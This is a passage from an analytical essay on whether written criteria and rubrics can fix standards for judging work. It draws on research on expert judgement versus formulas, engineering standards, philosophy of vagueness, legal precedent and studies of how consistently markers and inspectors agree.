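He then built a formula for each psychologist by finding the weights that best reproduced that person's ratings, without using the diagnoses. These formulas typically reached 0.31, slightly better than the psychologists themselves. The advantage persisted when he fitted a formula on some patients and compared it with the psychologist on others.

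Goldberg explained this with an equation from earlier research on judgement. A judge's accuracy is

*r* = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *R*ₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, *R*ₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings, and *G* is how closely those two sums agree. *C* is the agreement between the parts of the ratings and the diagnoses that the sums leave unexplained. The formula fitted to the judge has an accuracy of *G* *R*ₑ, because it is perfectly consistent and leaves out whatever the weighted sum doesn't explain in the judge's ratings.

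For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68 and *R*ₑ was 0.46, and their product is the formula's 0.31. Multiplying by *R*ₛ, which was 0.77, reduces the first term to 0.24. With *C* at 0.08, the second term adds back about 0.05. So the psychologists had some insight that no weighted sum captured, but they lost more through inconsistency than they gained from that insight.

Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, identified part of that insight. The psychologists gave extra weight to a patient's highest score among the scales linked to psychosis, and did the same for neurosis. This was sensible because one strong symptom was enough for a diagnosis. It is also a disjunctive rule of the kind Sadler thinks markers use. Goldberg had tested 65 non-additive rules that clinicians commonly used and found no more success than chance would produce. Adding the highest-score rule to the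 five-score formula raised its accuracy only from 0.44 to 0.46 in one set of patients, and from 0.41 to 0.45 in another.

Dawes also tested how much the weights matter. He and Bernard Corrigan took five earlier studies and replaced the fitted weights with random ones, choosing only whether each score should count for or against. They did this ten thousand times per study, and also tried equal weights. The figures are correlations with the right answer.

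| What people had to judge | Average judge | Formula fitted to the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| First-year grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| First-year grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

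The ellipse result is the hardest to reconcile with Sadler's argument about interactions. The experimenters calculated each value by multiplying size, eccentricity and greyness together in pairs and adding the three products, so the true rule was made up entirely of interactions. A plain sum of the three properties still reached 0.97. Dawes's explanation is that addition works well whenever more of a property is better, or at least no worse, whatever the levels of the others. This is true of most of what people want from a report. Extra accuracy, for example, seldom hurts. The winter shelter example is different because year-round costings are neither better nor worse in themselves. Sadler's argument is therefore sound for properties that have to match each other, but much weaker for properties that only strengthen each other.

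### Whether Sadler's reply holds

Sadler knew of this research and accepted that formulas sometimes match or beat experts, but he said that experts have consistently done better in other settings. He doesn't name the studies, and his claim is hard to reconcile with Dawes's review unless those experts had information that the formulas lacked. He then gave three reasons the results don't carry over to grading. Criteria for essays aren't measurements that behave like mathematical variables. Teachers choose criteria and weights without any accepted principle or evidence to guide them. And there is no outside outcome to check a grade against.

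The point about measurement isn't very strong. Several of the successful formulas used human opinions as inputs, including students' ratings of their peers' extraversion. Uneven scales do limited damage, because Dawes's argument requires only that higher scores go with better outcomes.

Arbitrary weights matter little for ranking a large group. If two properties are unrelated, a total that gives the first double weight still correlates at 0.80 with a total that gives the second double weight. But the weights can matter a great deal to one student. If a teacher reverses the weights in the earlier example, essay A still gets 7.0 but essay B drops to 5.2.

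Dawes largely agrees with Sadler about the choice of criteria. He says that experts are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining it, and that no formula can replace them in choosing what to look at. Meehl's psychologists saw only the 11 scores that went into the formula and never met the patients, so they couldn't notice anything that wasn't on the list. The fact that the formula outperformed them is good evidence against trusting experts to combine scores, but it is little evidence about emergent criteria.

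Two of the studies Dawes describes come closer to the director's situation. In one, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and rated the overall severity. Although the doctors had the whole biopsy in front of them, their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that used their own records of the features did. In the other, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's later opinion of the students, against 0.48 for an equally weighted sum of test score, college grades and college selectivity. The committee's figure is rather shaky because it comes from only 23 of the 111 students.

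Sadler's best answer is that these cases had a measurable outcome, such as how many months patients survived. No comparable outcome will show whether an essay deserved a B. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, because the outcome in the admissions study was itself the opinion of several teachers. Sadler considers using a panel's average verdict in this way and accepts that many fields treat such agreement as a form of objectivity, but he objects that it only checks one qualitative judgement against others.

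That is correct, but it also counts against him, because if no outcome can show that the formula is better than the director, none can show the reverse. Sadler concludes that holistic judgement is potentially truer because it is fuller and can take in nuances and combinations that a list can't. The psychologists' judgement was fuller than the formula in this sense, but it was less accurate. Sadler concedes that his criticism of preset criteria doesn't by itself make the case for holistic marking, whose traditional forms have well-documented faults, including bias and the influence of what a marker knows about the student personally.

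People can check whether judgments are consistent even when there is no outcome to compare them with. If the director would accept a report on Monday and reject the same report on Friday, at least one of those verdicts doesn't match her standard. Goldberg proposed his fitted formulas for situations like hers, where nobody can find out who was right. The director could score a few hundred past reports on her criteria, find the weights that best reproduce her own verdicts, and use them on new reports. A teacher could work out weights from last year's essays and publish them this year, which answers Sadler's objection that teachers couldn't announce such weights in advance.

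The fitted formula would remove her inconsistency along with anything she had noticed outside the list. A panel avoids this loss. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the average reached 0.35, compared with 0.33 for a formula fitted to it. Averaging cancelled much of the inconsistency and kept the insight. But most charities can't spare that many people for a report on a night shelter.

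Separate scoring can also help people who disagree about what they want. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to change to a hollow-point bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked policymakers which properties mattered and asked ballistics experts to rate bullets on them. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them seriously or harm bystanders, and all sides accepted it. The formula hadn't been tested against outcomes, but the new bullet was better than the old one on every listed property, so it would have scored higher under any weights. The weights do matter when comparing essays A and B, because neither is better on every criterion.

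Unlike these formulas, a brief also guides people who haven't started the work. A formula can succeed with finished cases partly because good properties tend to occur together, so the few on the list stand in for the many that aren't. A consultant who has read the list can work on those few and neglect the rest. To address a similar problem with patients, the MMPI includes scales for detecting defensive answers. A six-line brief has no such safeguard, so a list that sorts last year's reports quite well may do much worse once consultants are writing to it.

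## Why wording alone does not fix the level required

Even if the charity's director managed to list every property that matters in a shelter report, she would still have to say how much of each is enough. People usually use phrases such as "well supported" or "very clear" for this. Sadler argued in 2014 that these phrases can't keep the required level constant, either in a single rubric or in the national statements about graduates that Britain, Australia and many other countries were then developing.

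### Qualities and amounts

A written standard names qualities and amounts. In "the report integrates its evidence to a high degree", integration is the quality and "a high degree" is the amount. Sadler argues that in education the meaning of both depends on context.

Markers infer a quality like integration from the essay rather than observing it directly. Sadler takes a rubric that mentions integration and defines it as how well the parts of a work combine into a single whole. That definition overlaps with consistent focus, support for assertions and the progression of ideas, all of which appear elsewhere in the same rubric, so two markers could reasonably disagree about where integration stops.

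The amounts are even less definite. One grade scale that Sadler examined uses words like "strong", "moderate" and "limited", qualified by "generally" and "mostly", without showing where "limited" ends and "moderate" begins. Some statements have no word for the amount. Almost anyone who finishes a degree can demonstrate some skill, so a requirement that graduates "can demonstrate" a skill leaves the reader to supply the threshold, even though it looks like a yes-or-no matter.

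Readers supply the required level from the work they know. "Outstanding" means standing out from a background, and the background may be this year's class. In the 1950s Helson, whose adaptation-level theory Sadler had used earlier, studied how the amounts people attach to common words change with the background. Sadler thinks this shift in meaning explains why one rubric can serve equally well for first-year, final-year and graduate students. A first-year student may earn "thorough analysis" for work that wouldn't earn it at graduate level. This is convenient for teachers, but a person who has only the rubric can't tell which level it describes. Two universities can also agree on every word of a national statement and then award the same degree for quite different work.

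### A written standard that works

Sadler doesn't object to written standards in general. His example of a successful one is the Australian and New Zealand rule for workplace eye protectors, Standards Australia's *Personal eye protection, Part 1* (2010). To test for medium impact resistance, a technician fits the protector to a dummy head and fires a steel ball 6 mm across at it, at 45 metres per second. She aims at each lens from the front, at the frame above the lens, and at the lens from the side. The protector fails if

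- a lens cracks right through into two or more pieces,
- more than 5 mg of material comes off the far side of the lens,
- the ball passes through the lens, or
- the ball or any part of the protector touches the dummy's eye.

The ball may exceed the intended speed of 45 metres per second by up to 1.5 but may not fall below it, so a laboratory can make the test slightly harder than intended but never easier.

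Words are enough here because of five features:

1. Each property comes with a procedure for finding out how much of it there is. The standard has 26 appendices, and most of them set out apparatus and steps for a test.
2. The amounts are readings in units that mean the same to any scientifically trained person. The limit is still 5 mg for a technician who has just tested a hundred dreadful lenses.
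3. The properties are separable. A technician can test impact resistance without considering ventilation.
4. The rule for combining results is explicit. A protector that fails one test fails overall.
5. The detail comes to an end. Once the technician knows that the ball is steel and 6 mm across, describing it further wouldn't change what she does.

People still had to use judgement, but they used it before the testing started. A committee chose the figures of 45 metres per second and 5 mg, and an employer still has to decide whether medium impact resistance is enough for a particular workshop. The committee could set figures because "safe for the eyes" translates fairly well into things a laboratory can measure. Sadler doesn't think academic standards can be put in the same form.

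The level also stays the same until somebody deliberately changes it, and others can see by how much. Standards Australia amended the 2010 rule twice and in May 2026 revised part of it into a new standard, *Eye and face protection for occupational use* (2026). The British standards body BSI (2025) reports that the corresponding European change raised the share of light that an ordinary untinted lens must let through from 74.4 to 80 per cent. A university would find it very hard to say how much its requirement for a "good" essay had changed over the same years.

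The contrast isn't absolute. The newer European standard also requires protectors to be free of scattered light "as far as reasonably practicable", a phrase that could easily appear in a rubric. But the standard includes a test with a minimum result, so a manufacturer doesn't have to guess what the phrase means.

### Adding detail to "well supported"

Sadler argues that adding detail to a rubric does not make it as definite as the steel ball, because each new description uses the same kind of words as the one it explains. Suppose the director adds a line to her brief requiring a well-supported recommendation, and a consultant asks how well supported it must be. In each round below, she defines the judgement words that remain from the previous round.

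| Round | What the director writes | Words that still need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The recommendation is well supported. | well |
| 1 | Every important claim behind the recommendation has enough evidence from reliable sources. | important, enough, reliable |
| 2 | A claim is important if the case would be seriously weaker without it. Enough evidence means two sources that bear directly on the claim. A reliable source is a body with relevant expertise. | seriously, directly, relevant |
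| 3 | A case is seriously weaker if a reasonable board member might change her vote. A source bears directly on a claim if it concerns a comparable shelter. Expertise is relevant if the body has done substantial work on homelessness for five years. | reasonable, comparable, substantial |

After three rounds the brief is much longer and contains three judgement words instead of one. A fourth round would have to define "comparable", presumably as similar in size, funding and residents' needs, and the consultant could then ask how similar.

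The director could end this by using only numbers, as she has already done with "two sources" and "five years". But these numbers change the requirement as well as clarifying it. Two weak sources now meet it, while one excellent official count of rough sleepers doesn't. The eye-protector committee could accept a number because it had a good physical test for the danger. The director has no comparable measure of how strongly evidence supports a conclusion.

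The extra detail still helps. After the third round, the consultant knows that one source per claim won't be enough, and that the most important claims are those that might change a board member's vote. Sadler accepts that spelling out a term may help a student or a marker, but argues that the process never arrives at a fixed level. Each round can still rule out some reports that the previous one let through. Whether another round is worthwhile depends on how many reports it rules out and how much more the consultant has to read.

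### Longer and longer specifications

Britain's National Vocational Qualifications, which began in the 1980s, ran into this problem. They certified that people could do a particular job, and candidates had to meet every one of a set of written outcomes and criteria. Alison Wolf, an education researcher, argued that such criteria can never be completely unambiguous. As Newton, Curcin and colleagues (2024) summarise her argument in *Responding to Criticisms of the CASLO Approach (Report A)*, assessors apply the criteria inconsistently, so officials are tempted to write them out in more detail, and the documents may become so unwieldy that people stop using them. In Times Higher Education's *Trying to box clever*, Wolf made a similar complaint about universities, where she said staff were spending more time arguing about phrases and less on finding out whether anyone understood them.

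Newton and colleagues also report that assessors working for different employers sometimes had quite different ideas of the "industry standard". Food that a trainee cook presents well enough to meet the standard in a hospital canteen might not meet it in an expensive hotel. Sadler describes the same stretching in universities.

NVQs combined results by the same rule as the eye-protector standard, but without its tests. This makes extra detail risky. Suppose a competent candidate faces 30 criteria, and the assessor has an independent 98 per cent chance of judging each one correctly. The chance that the candidate passes all of them is

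0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

If officials split every criterion in two to make it clearer, and the assessor is no more accurate than before, the chance falls from 0.55 to 0.98⁶⁰, or about 0.30. The added detail has to halve the assessor's error rate, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, to bring the chance back to 0.55. Candidates who can try again or who have a lenient assessor will do better than this. When scores are added up, by contrast, errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

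The evidence against NVQs is weaker than the criticism of them might suggest. Newton and colleagues, at England's exams regulator, Ofqual, warn that most of it dates from the 1990s, when the qualifications were new and changing, and that some of the most persuasive studies were very small. They also think the academic literature was skewed against NVQs. In one evaluation, 38 per cent of assessors believed many candidates passed who shouldn't have, but another researcher suggested the judgements may have been no less accurate than those in public examinations. So detailed criteria didn't remove inconsistency, but it is hard to say whether they made it worse.

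### Wittgenstein on following a rule

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains a more general version of the problem. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes the right numbers up to 1000 and then continues 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he went on in the same way. He had understood the instruction as "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and so on". The teacher can give him a second rule for applying the first, but he can misunderstand that one too, because no rule can settle how it should be applied.

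Wittgenstein's point supports Sadler less than it seems to because, like Polanyi's argument about words, it applies to precise instructions as well as vague ones. A technician could take "5 mg" to mean 5 mg on weekdays and 10 mg at weekends, and more wording might not correct her. Wittgenstein's point therefore can't explain why the eye-protector standard works better than a rubric.

Wittgenstein did not conclude that rules are useless. Philosophers still argue about his answer, but on a common reading, people can follow a rule without interpreting it because training and shared practice have taught them how to apply it to new cases. Sadler similarly assumes a scientifically literate community. He says that any competent person can apply the eye-protector rule, but adds that this person must know what steel, diameter and velocity are.

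Both kinds of standard therefore need trained readers. Technicians agree far more closely than essay markers do, and they can settle an argument about 5 mg by weighing the fragments. Sadler insists that the two standards differ in kind, not just in degree. The technicians' physical procedure, which strangers can repeat, is a big difference. But some standards lie in between, such as the European rule on scattered light. Essay markers can also become more like technicians if they learn to apply the wording of their criteria in the same way.

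Wittgenstein also defended inexact instructions. If someone points to a spot in a city square and says "stand roughly here", the other person usually knows what to do. Drawing a boundary wouldn't necessarily make the instruction more useful. But the instruction works partly because of the pointing, and "roughly here" would be little help in a letter.

### How courts apply vague words

Lawyers routinely use vague standards. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Nobody needs an example to see that the rule excludes a family car, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. "Well supported" works similarly. A shelter report with no evidence for its main claim isn't well supported on any sensible reading, so the director can reject it on the wording alone. If half the reports she receives are like this, she can reject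 half of them using only those two vague words.

For less obvious cases, courts look at earlier decisions. The English law of negligence requires people to take reasonable care, a standard at least as flexible as anything in a rubric. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball had hit a woman outside her house. Balls had left that ground only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club hadn't been negligent. In *Miller v Jackson* (1977), balls were landing among new houses several times a season, and a majority of the Court of Appeal found the club negligent. The legal test was the same both times, but a lawyer who had read the two judgments could advise a third club much better than one who had read only the words "reasonable care".

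Sadler could reasonably count this in his favour, because the courts rely on reported cases as well as wording. A reported case contains the facts, the decision and the reasons for it, which resemble the three parts of the triplets he recommends for showing a standard.

Some legal standards refer to a profession directly. Under the test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), an English court asks whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what a doctor did. The test is easy to write down, but it doesn't describe the level of care required, so a judge with no medical training needs expert witnesses to apply it.

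Sadler points out that shared practice is not enough. A group of assessors may agree closely with each other and still use a different standard from another group. They may also drift together over the years without noticing. Courts have some protection against both problems, because higher courts bind lower ones and old decisions stay on record. A marking team that keeps no old essays has no such protection. Even if its members agree perfectly about what "good" means this year, next year's team will have no essays to compare its standard with.

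### Vague words and elastic words

3:16 AM's *On the Fruitful Fusion of Williamson's, Sorensen's and Fine's Theories Of Vagueness*, an essay that applies philosophical work on vagueness to marking, separates three problems that people often confuse. A phrase is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning, as "critical evaluation" does if it could mean either giving counterarguments or assessing the quality of the evidence. Measurement noise comes from causes such as tired markers. A word is vague when it has no clear boundary, even when competent people use it properly. More detail can remove ambiguity and training can reduce noise, but according to the essay neither can remove vagueness.

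Imagine a report with sources for all 40 of its figures, and a director who deletes the sources one at a time. The report is well supported at the start and isn't at the end, but it's hard to believe that any single deletion made the difference. Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen think one deletion did, although nobody can find out which. Suppose it was the thirteenth. After twelve deletions, the director correctly believes the report is well supported. But she would still believe this after the thirteenth, when it is false, so her belief after twelve is too lucky to count as knowledge.

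Kit Fine locates vagueness in the series of reports as a whole. He agrees that, for any single report, nobody can coherently deny that it either is or isn't well supported. But he thinks people can coherently deny that the question has a definite answer for every report in the series.

If Williamson and Sorensen are right, words can fix a level. "Well supported" would have an exact threshold, but nobody could know where it is. If Fine is right, the phrase need not have a sharp threshold. Neither theory implies that vague words carry no standard. Under either one, the director can use the words to decide clear cases, but she needs some other way to deal with borderline ones.

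Vagueness also affects examples. If the director sends consultants a folder of accepted reports, there may still be no clear answer to whether a new report is as good as those. 3:16 AM warns that exemplars can hide vagueness by making the range of work look smoother than it is. It recommends including some that don't fit the expected pattern, such as an excellent essay on *Macbeth* that argues against using historical context when the rubric asks for it. So vagueness alone is no reason to prefer examples to words.

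Sadler's point about stretching gives a better reason. He discusses it together with unclear boundaries, but they are different problems. "Tall" is vague even when people are talking only about jockeys, and its threshold also moves when they start talking about basketball players. Naming the group stops the threshold from moving between groups but leaves the vagueness. The director could write "well supported compared with the reports that councils usually fund". This would help a consultant who has read such reports, but one who hasn't would need to see some. Those reports would stay the same even if this year's batch were weak.

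Sadler's argument gives good support to his most careful claim, that a written standard on its own has no unique interpretation for different people in different places and at different times. He goes beyond that argument when he calls such descriptions "theoretically incapable of adequately representing standards", because whether a description is adequate depends on who reads it and how much precision they need. "Reasonable care" has no unique interpretation either, but courts still apply it with the help of precedent. Vague words might settle most cases among people who have judged a lot of the same work, but the only way to find out is to measure how often those people disagree. The director's brief could be almost sufficient for a consultant who has written thirty shelter reports for councils, but of little use to one writing her first.

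## What studies of assessors show about written criteria

Researchers can measure how often trained readers disagree by giving several of them the same work and comparing their judgments. Much of the evidence about university marking comes from the British education researcher Sue Bloxham and her colleagues. They recorded how lecturers use written criteria and compared what different lecturers see in the same essays.

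### Grading first and checking afterwards

In *Mark my words* (2011), Bloxham, Boyd and Orr asked twelve lecturers at two universities to think aloud while grading two written assignments. The lecturers judged each assignment as a whole. Many did not use the written criteria, and the others mostly turned to them late, to refine, check or justify a grade they already had in mind.

Bloxham's *Investigating the mismatch between the policy and practice of assessment judgement* describes the same habit among 25 tutors at three universities, in subjects from medicine to art and design. British universities usually award a first for a mark of 70 or more, an upper second for 60 to 69 and a lower second for 50 to 59. One tutor read a whole essay thinking it was an upper second, began to wonder if it was a first, and only then opened the faculty's table of grade descriptions. Another had given two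 pieces 62 and 58, and considered raising the first to 63 or 64 and lowering the second to 56 so that the gap matched his comments. He was grading the pieces partly against each other, which preset criteria are supposed to prevent.

These recordings are better evidence of how markers depart from the official procedure than the conversations Sadler relied on, but they don't show that the criteria had no effect. The tutor with the 62 and the 58 said he could list all the criteria but saw no point, because he had absorbed them. Someone who has used a rubric for ten years may follow it without looking at it, which would sound the same on a recording as ignoring it. If tutors had absorbed the same standard, they should reach similar verdicts on the same work.

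### What 24 assessors noticed

Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues (2016), in *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking*, tested this with 24 experienced assessors from 20 British universities in psychology, nursing, chemistry and history. Each assessor read five pieces of student work from their own discipline, all near the border between an upper and a lower second.

The researchers used a repertory grid, a technique the psychologist George Kelly devised to find out what distinctions people make without asking them to list any. An assessor looks at three pieces and says what two share that the third lacks. A historian might say that two essays have an excellent argument and the third an adequate one. That contrast counts as one of her implicit criteria, and she then scores all five essays on it from 1 to 5. She repeats this with other sets of three until she has no new contrasts.

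This is what one historian produced, with some scales reversed so that 5 is always the better end:

| What the historian noticed | Essay A | Essay B | Essay C | Essay D | Essay E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Breadth and detail of knowledge | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Answering the question | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Use of other historians' interpretations | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
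| Structure | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Academic register | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Quality of the prose | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Grade | first | first | low upper second | 59 or 60 | first |

This historian gave Essay E a first despite thinking it had the worst structure and prose of the five. Sadler describes work like this, which is excellent without being outstanding on each criterion. But adding up each essay's seven scores gives 32, 28, 13, 12 and 24, so the three firsts still come out on top. A crude sum does well here, as it did in the studies Dawes reviewed. It is harder to explain why this historian gave three of the essays at least 70 when all five were supposed to be worth about 60.

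Bloxham and her colleagues found five sources of inconsistency in the historians' scores. Assessors used different criteria, understood shared criteria differently, expected different levels on the same criterion, and gave the criteria different weights. Some criteria also combined several narrower ones, so two assessors could respond to different parts of the same criterion.

Bloxham reports that assessors across the four disciplines came up with 37 criteria between them, 13 of which came from one assessor only. The psychologists and the historians each used 18 criteria, of which the written criteria listed 7. In nursing, the written list covered 5 out of 15. This fits Sadler's claim that any list is a small sample of what assessors respond to, although the grid records differences that assessors notice, which may include some they wouldn't count towards a grade.

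Assessors who used the same criterion still scored the same essay differently. Four psychologists used "argument" as a criterion. One thought essay C had the strongest argument of the five essays, while the other three put it at the bottom of their scales. This was partly because they defined the ends of their scales differently. One scale ran from strong argument to weak argument, and another from a clear line of argument to a "really confused answer", so a low score on the second was a more serious criticism.

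Bloxham's team found 17 criteria that at least four assessors in a discipline had used, which gave 85 chances to compare their scores for the same piece on the same criterion. The assessors gave identical scores in two cases and roughly similar ones in nine. In 42 cases (49 per cent), the scores included both a 1 and a 5, the two ends of the scale. Four to six people picking scores at random would do the same between 31 and 52 per cent of the time, so the assessors' spread was about what guessing would produce. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the grid starts by putting two pieces at one end of the scale and one at the other, which encourages extreme scores.

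Their overall rankings weren't much closer. All five psychologists who entered marks ranked essay B joint second or higher and essay A third or lower, but essays C and D each came first with one assessor and last with another. The average correlation between rankings across the ten pairs of psychologists was only about 0.09. Among the chemists, who were judging exam answers, two ranked one answer first and two others ranked it near the bottom.

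The choice of borderline work makes the disagreement look worse than it would be in ordinary marking, because work of similar quality is harder to rank. The assessors would surely have agreed more about a batch that ranged from fails to firsts. The researchers also wanted to know what people notice in actual work, as opposed to what a marking guide tells them to notice, so the study doesn't test whether sticking closely to a rubric would have made the assessors agree more.

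### Inspectors with one code

Restaurant inspection should be easier to standardise than essay marking, because inspectors all check physical conditions, such as the temperature of a fridge, against the same written code. The health department for Seattle and King County also describes its inspectors as highly trained in food safety in *Two heads are better than one* (Public Health Insider, 2016).

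*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes a randomised trial in that department. Half of the inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks visiting restaurants with a colleague. They took turns leading the inspection, scored violations separately and then compared notes. At weekly meetings, the group went over the parts of the code that had caused the most trouble. The other inspectors worked alone as usual.

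When two inspectors observed identical conditions, they disagreed 60 per cent of the time. Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, make clear that this is the share of joint inspections in which the pair cited major items of the code differently. It doesn't mean that they disagreed about 60 per cent of the items. Suppose that an inspection covers 20 items and that two inspectors have an independent 4.5 per cent chance of disagreeing about each. The chance of at least one disagreement is

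1 − 0.955²⁰ ≈ 0.60

So the inspectors could have agreed on the great majority of individual items, but one extra major violation can still change a restaurant's result.

More detailed wording had not made health inspectors consistent. The US Food and Drug Administration's model food code runs to nearly 800 pages, and health codes still contain vague phrases such as "adequate spacing" between foods. Two Seattle inspectors watched the same restaurant make Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether to cite it. Ho reports that inspectors differed about how serious a risk was and how the code applied to it. Some pairs agreed about the danger but still cited it differently.

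Peer review raised the number of violations that inspectors recorded by 17 to 19 per cent in more than 28,000 inspections they carried out alone. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anything, which narrowed the gap between lenient and strict inspectors. Ho writes cautiously that peer review "appeared" to reduce the variation, and Ho and Elias say that a lot of variation remained.

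The trial shows that people can improve a written standard a good deal by finding out where its readers differ. It doesn't show that discussion succeeded where writing failed, because the department also used the disagreements to write new guidance. Inspectors also learned things that no one had thought to write down. Three mentioned learning from a colleague with 18 years in the job, who always asked delicatessen managers whether they could take their meat slicer apart, because a slicer can look spotless and be filthy inside.

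The county later began displaying ratings at restaurants, and inspectors then cited fewer critical violations. An independent team that visited restaurants without reporting to the owners found no matching improvement in food handling. Ho and Elias conclude that the ratings made inspectors more lenient. In effect, the inspectors' threshold for citing a violation had risen because a citation now did more harm to the owner.

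### What rubrics improve

The best-known review of scoring with rubrics is more favourable to written criteria than Bloxham's work. Jonsson and Svingby (2007), in *The use of scoring rubrics*, examined 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, topic-specific, and accompanied by exemplars or assessor training. In most of the results, two assessors gave the same score 55 to 75 per cent of the time, and scores within one point of each other more than 90 per cent of the time.

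The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two people choosing at random on a four-level rubric would be within one level of each other 62.5 per cent of the time. They would match exactly only 25 per cent of the time, so exact agreement of 55 to 75 per cent is a real improvement on chance. The historians and psychologists fell far short of that, though the essays they marked were more alike and they had no training for the task.

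Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, likewise found that university assessors who use a rubric tend to interpret students' work in relatively similar ways. However, *What do we know about rubrics used in higher education?* compares three later reviews covering 142 papers, few of them about universities, and finds no conclusive answer on how to create and validate a rubric for a university course.

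In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) looked for the evidence behind each criticism of rubrics and found that several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Their objection to such evidence is fair against Sadler's 2009 paper, but it has less force against think-aloud recordings and grids of scores.

They also say many critics wrongly assume rubrics are only for final grades. *Revitalising rubrics*, a summary for teachers from the Chartered College of Teaching, says most of the remaining criticisms disappear when teachers use rubrics to help students improve. But that doesn't help an assessor who has to give a verdict. The charity's director must accept the shelter report or send it back, and she needs to know whether her six lines are good enough for that decision.

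### Agreement and validity

All these agreement figures measure reliability, which is how consistently assessors score the same work. They don't measure validity, which is whether the scores reflect the quality they are supposed to reflect. Two assessors who grade essays by counting references will agree perfectly, but both may be wrong about which essay is better. A rubric can therefore raise agreement by directing assessors to whatever is easiest to see.

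Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, tested rubrics with two sample answers they had written themselves. One had clean grammar and spelling but didn't fully answer the question, while the other answered every part of it but was full of mechanical errors. Participants graded a sample once without a rubric and once with one. Mechanics influenced them more than content even when they had the rubric. Rezaei and Lovorn concluded that rubrics may not improve reliability or validity if assessors have not been properly trained to use them.

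Jonsson and Svingby reached a similar view from the 75 studies they reviewed, concluding that using a rubric does not in itself make judgements valid. Reddy and Andrade found that validity studies often focused on whether the rubric's language was clear and appropriate, which is close to Sadler's concern about wording. Validity is also uncertain in restaurant inspection. More recorded violations may mean better inspections, but Ho and Elias describe the evidence as mixed on whether inspection scores are associated with outbreaks of illness.

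Low agreement does put a ceiling on validity. Suppose that each assessor's score is made up of the true quality of the work plus errors of her own, and that different assessors' errors are unrelated. If two assessors' scores correlate at *ρ*, each of them correlates with the true quality at

√*ρ*

With a correlation of 0.6 between assessors, the figure is about 0.77. With the psychologists' correlation of 0.09, it is 0.3, so even if there was a right order for those five essays, the student could learn very little about it from one psychologist's ranking.

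Defenders of rubrics now ask for much of what Sadler asks for. Jönsson and Prins (2019), in *Transparency in Assessment*, recommend using exemplars and feedback to tie criteria to the practice they come from, and Jonsson and Svingby found that rubrics worked best with exemplars or training. Researchers still dispute how much written criteria contribute once exemplars are available. Studies can't settle this by comparing a rubric alone with no rubric, or a rubric plus training with neither.

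### Why experts disagree if they share a standard

Bloxham's results also challenge Sadler's account. If experienced assessors share a standard that words can't express, they should agree when they judge from experience, however the criteria are worded. But the psychologists hardly agreed. There may be no shared standard, assessors may share one but apply it erratically, or there may be several, each shared by a small group.

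A simple model helps to separate these possibilities. Suppose the variation in an assessor's scores has three sources: a standard she shares with other assessors (*S*), a standard of her own or of her department (*P*), and chance (*N*), such as tiredness or the essay she read just before. *S*, *P* and *N* are the proportions of the variation that come from each source, so they add up to 1. Two assessors have only the shared standard in common, so their scores correlate at *S*. If one assessor marks the same work twice and has forgotten her first marks, her two sets of scores correlate at *S* + *P*. For example, if two assessors' scores correlate at 0.4 and one assessor's two sets of scores correlate at 0.7, then 40 per cent of the variation is shared, 30 per cent is personal or local, and 30 per cent is chance.

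Bloxham's assessors scored each piece once, so her data can't separate the personal part from chance. Data on people who each judge many cases can, because chance averages out. Ho cites the New York immigration judges, who all decide whether an applicant has a "well-founded fear" of persecution and who receive cases without regard to their merits. Among judges with more than a hundred cases, one granted asylum in 6 per cent and another in 91 per cent. If all of them applied one standard that led to a 50 per cent grant rate, nearly every judge with a hundred cases would fall between 40 and 60 per cent. These two judges were consistently applying different levels of proof, rather than applying the same level erratically. The Seattle inspectors who seldom cited anything were probably doing the same.

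Assessors who differ in this way may still agree about which work is better. If one marker gives every essay five points more than another, they rank the essays the same but apply different standards. This disagreement is fairly easy to fix, because a few agreed examples can show both markers where the line is. The psychologists' disagreement was harder to fix because they ranked the work differently.

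Local standards might explain some of that disagreement. The 24 assessors came from 20 universities, so hardly any two were colleagues, and the study would have found disagreement even if every department had a firm standard of its own. The 25 tutors who thought aloud while marking felt strongly that their discipline shared its standards. But the 24 assessors in the later study told Bloxham that they had few opportunities to compare their own standards with those of the wider discipline. Sharing an employer isn't enough to produce agreement, however. The Seattle inspectors had one employer and one code, but they differed until they started visiting restaurants together.

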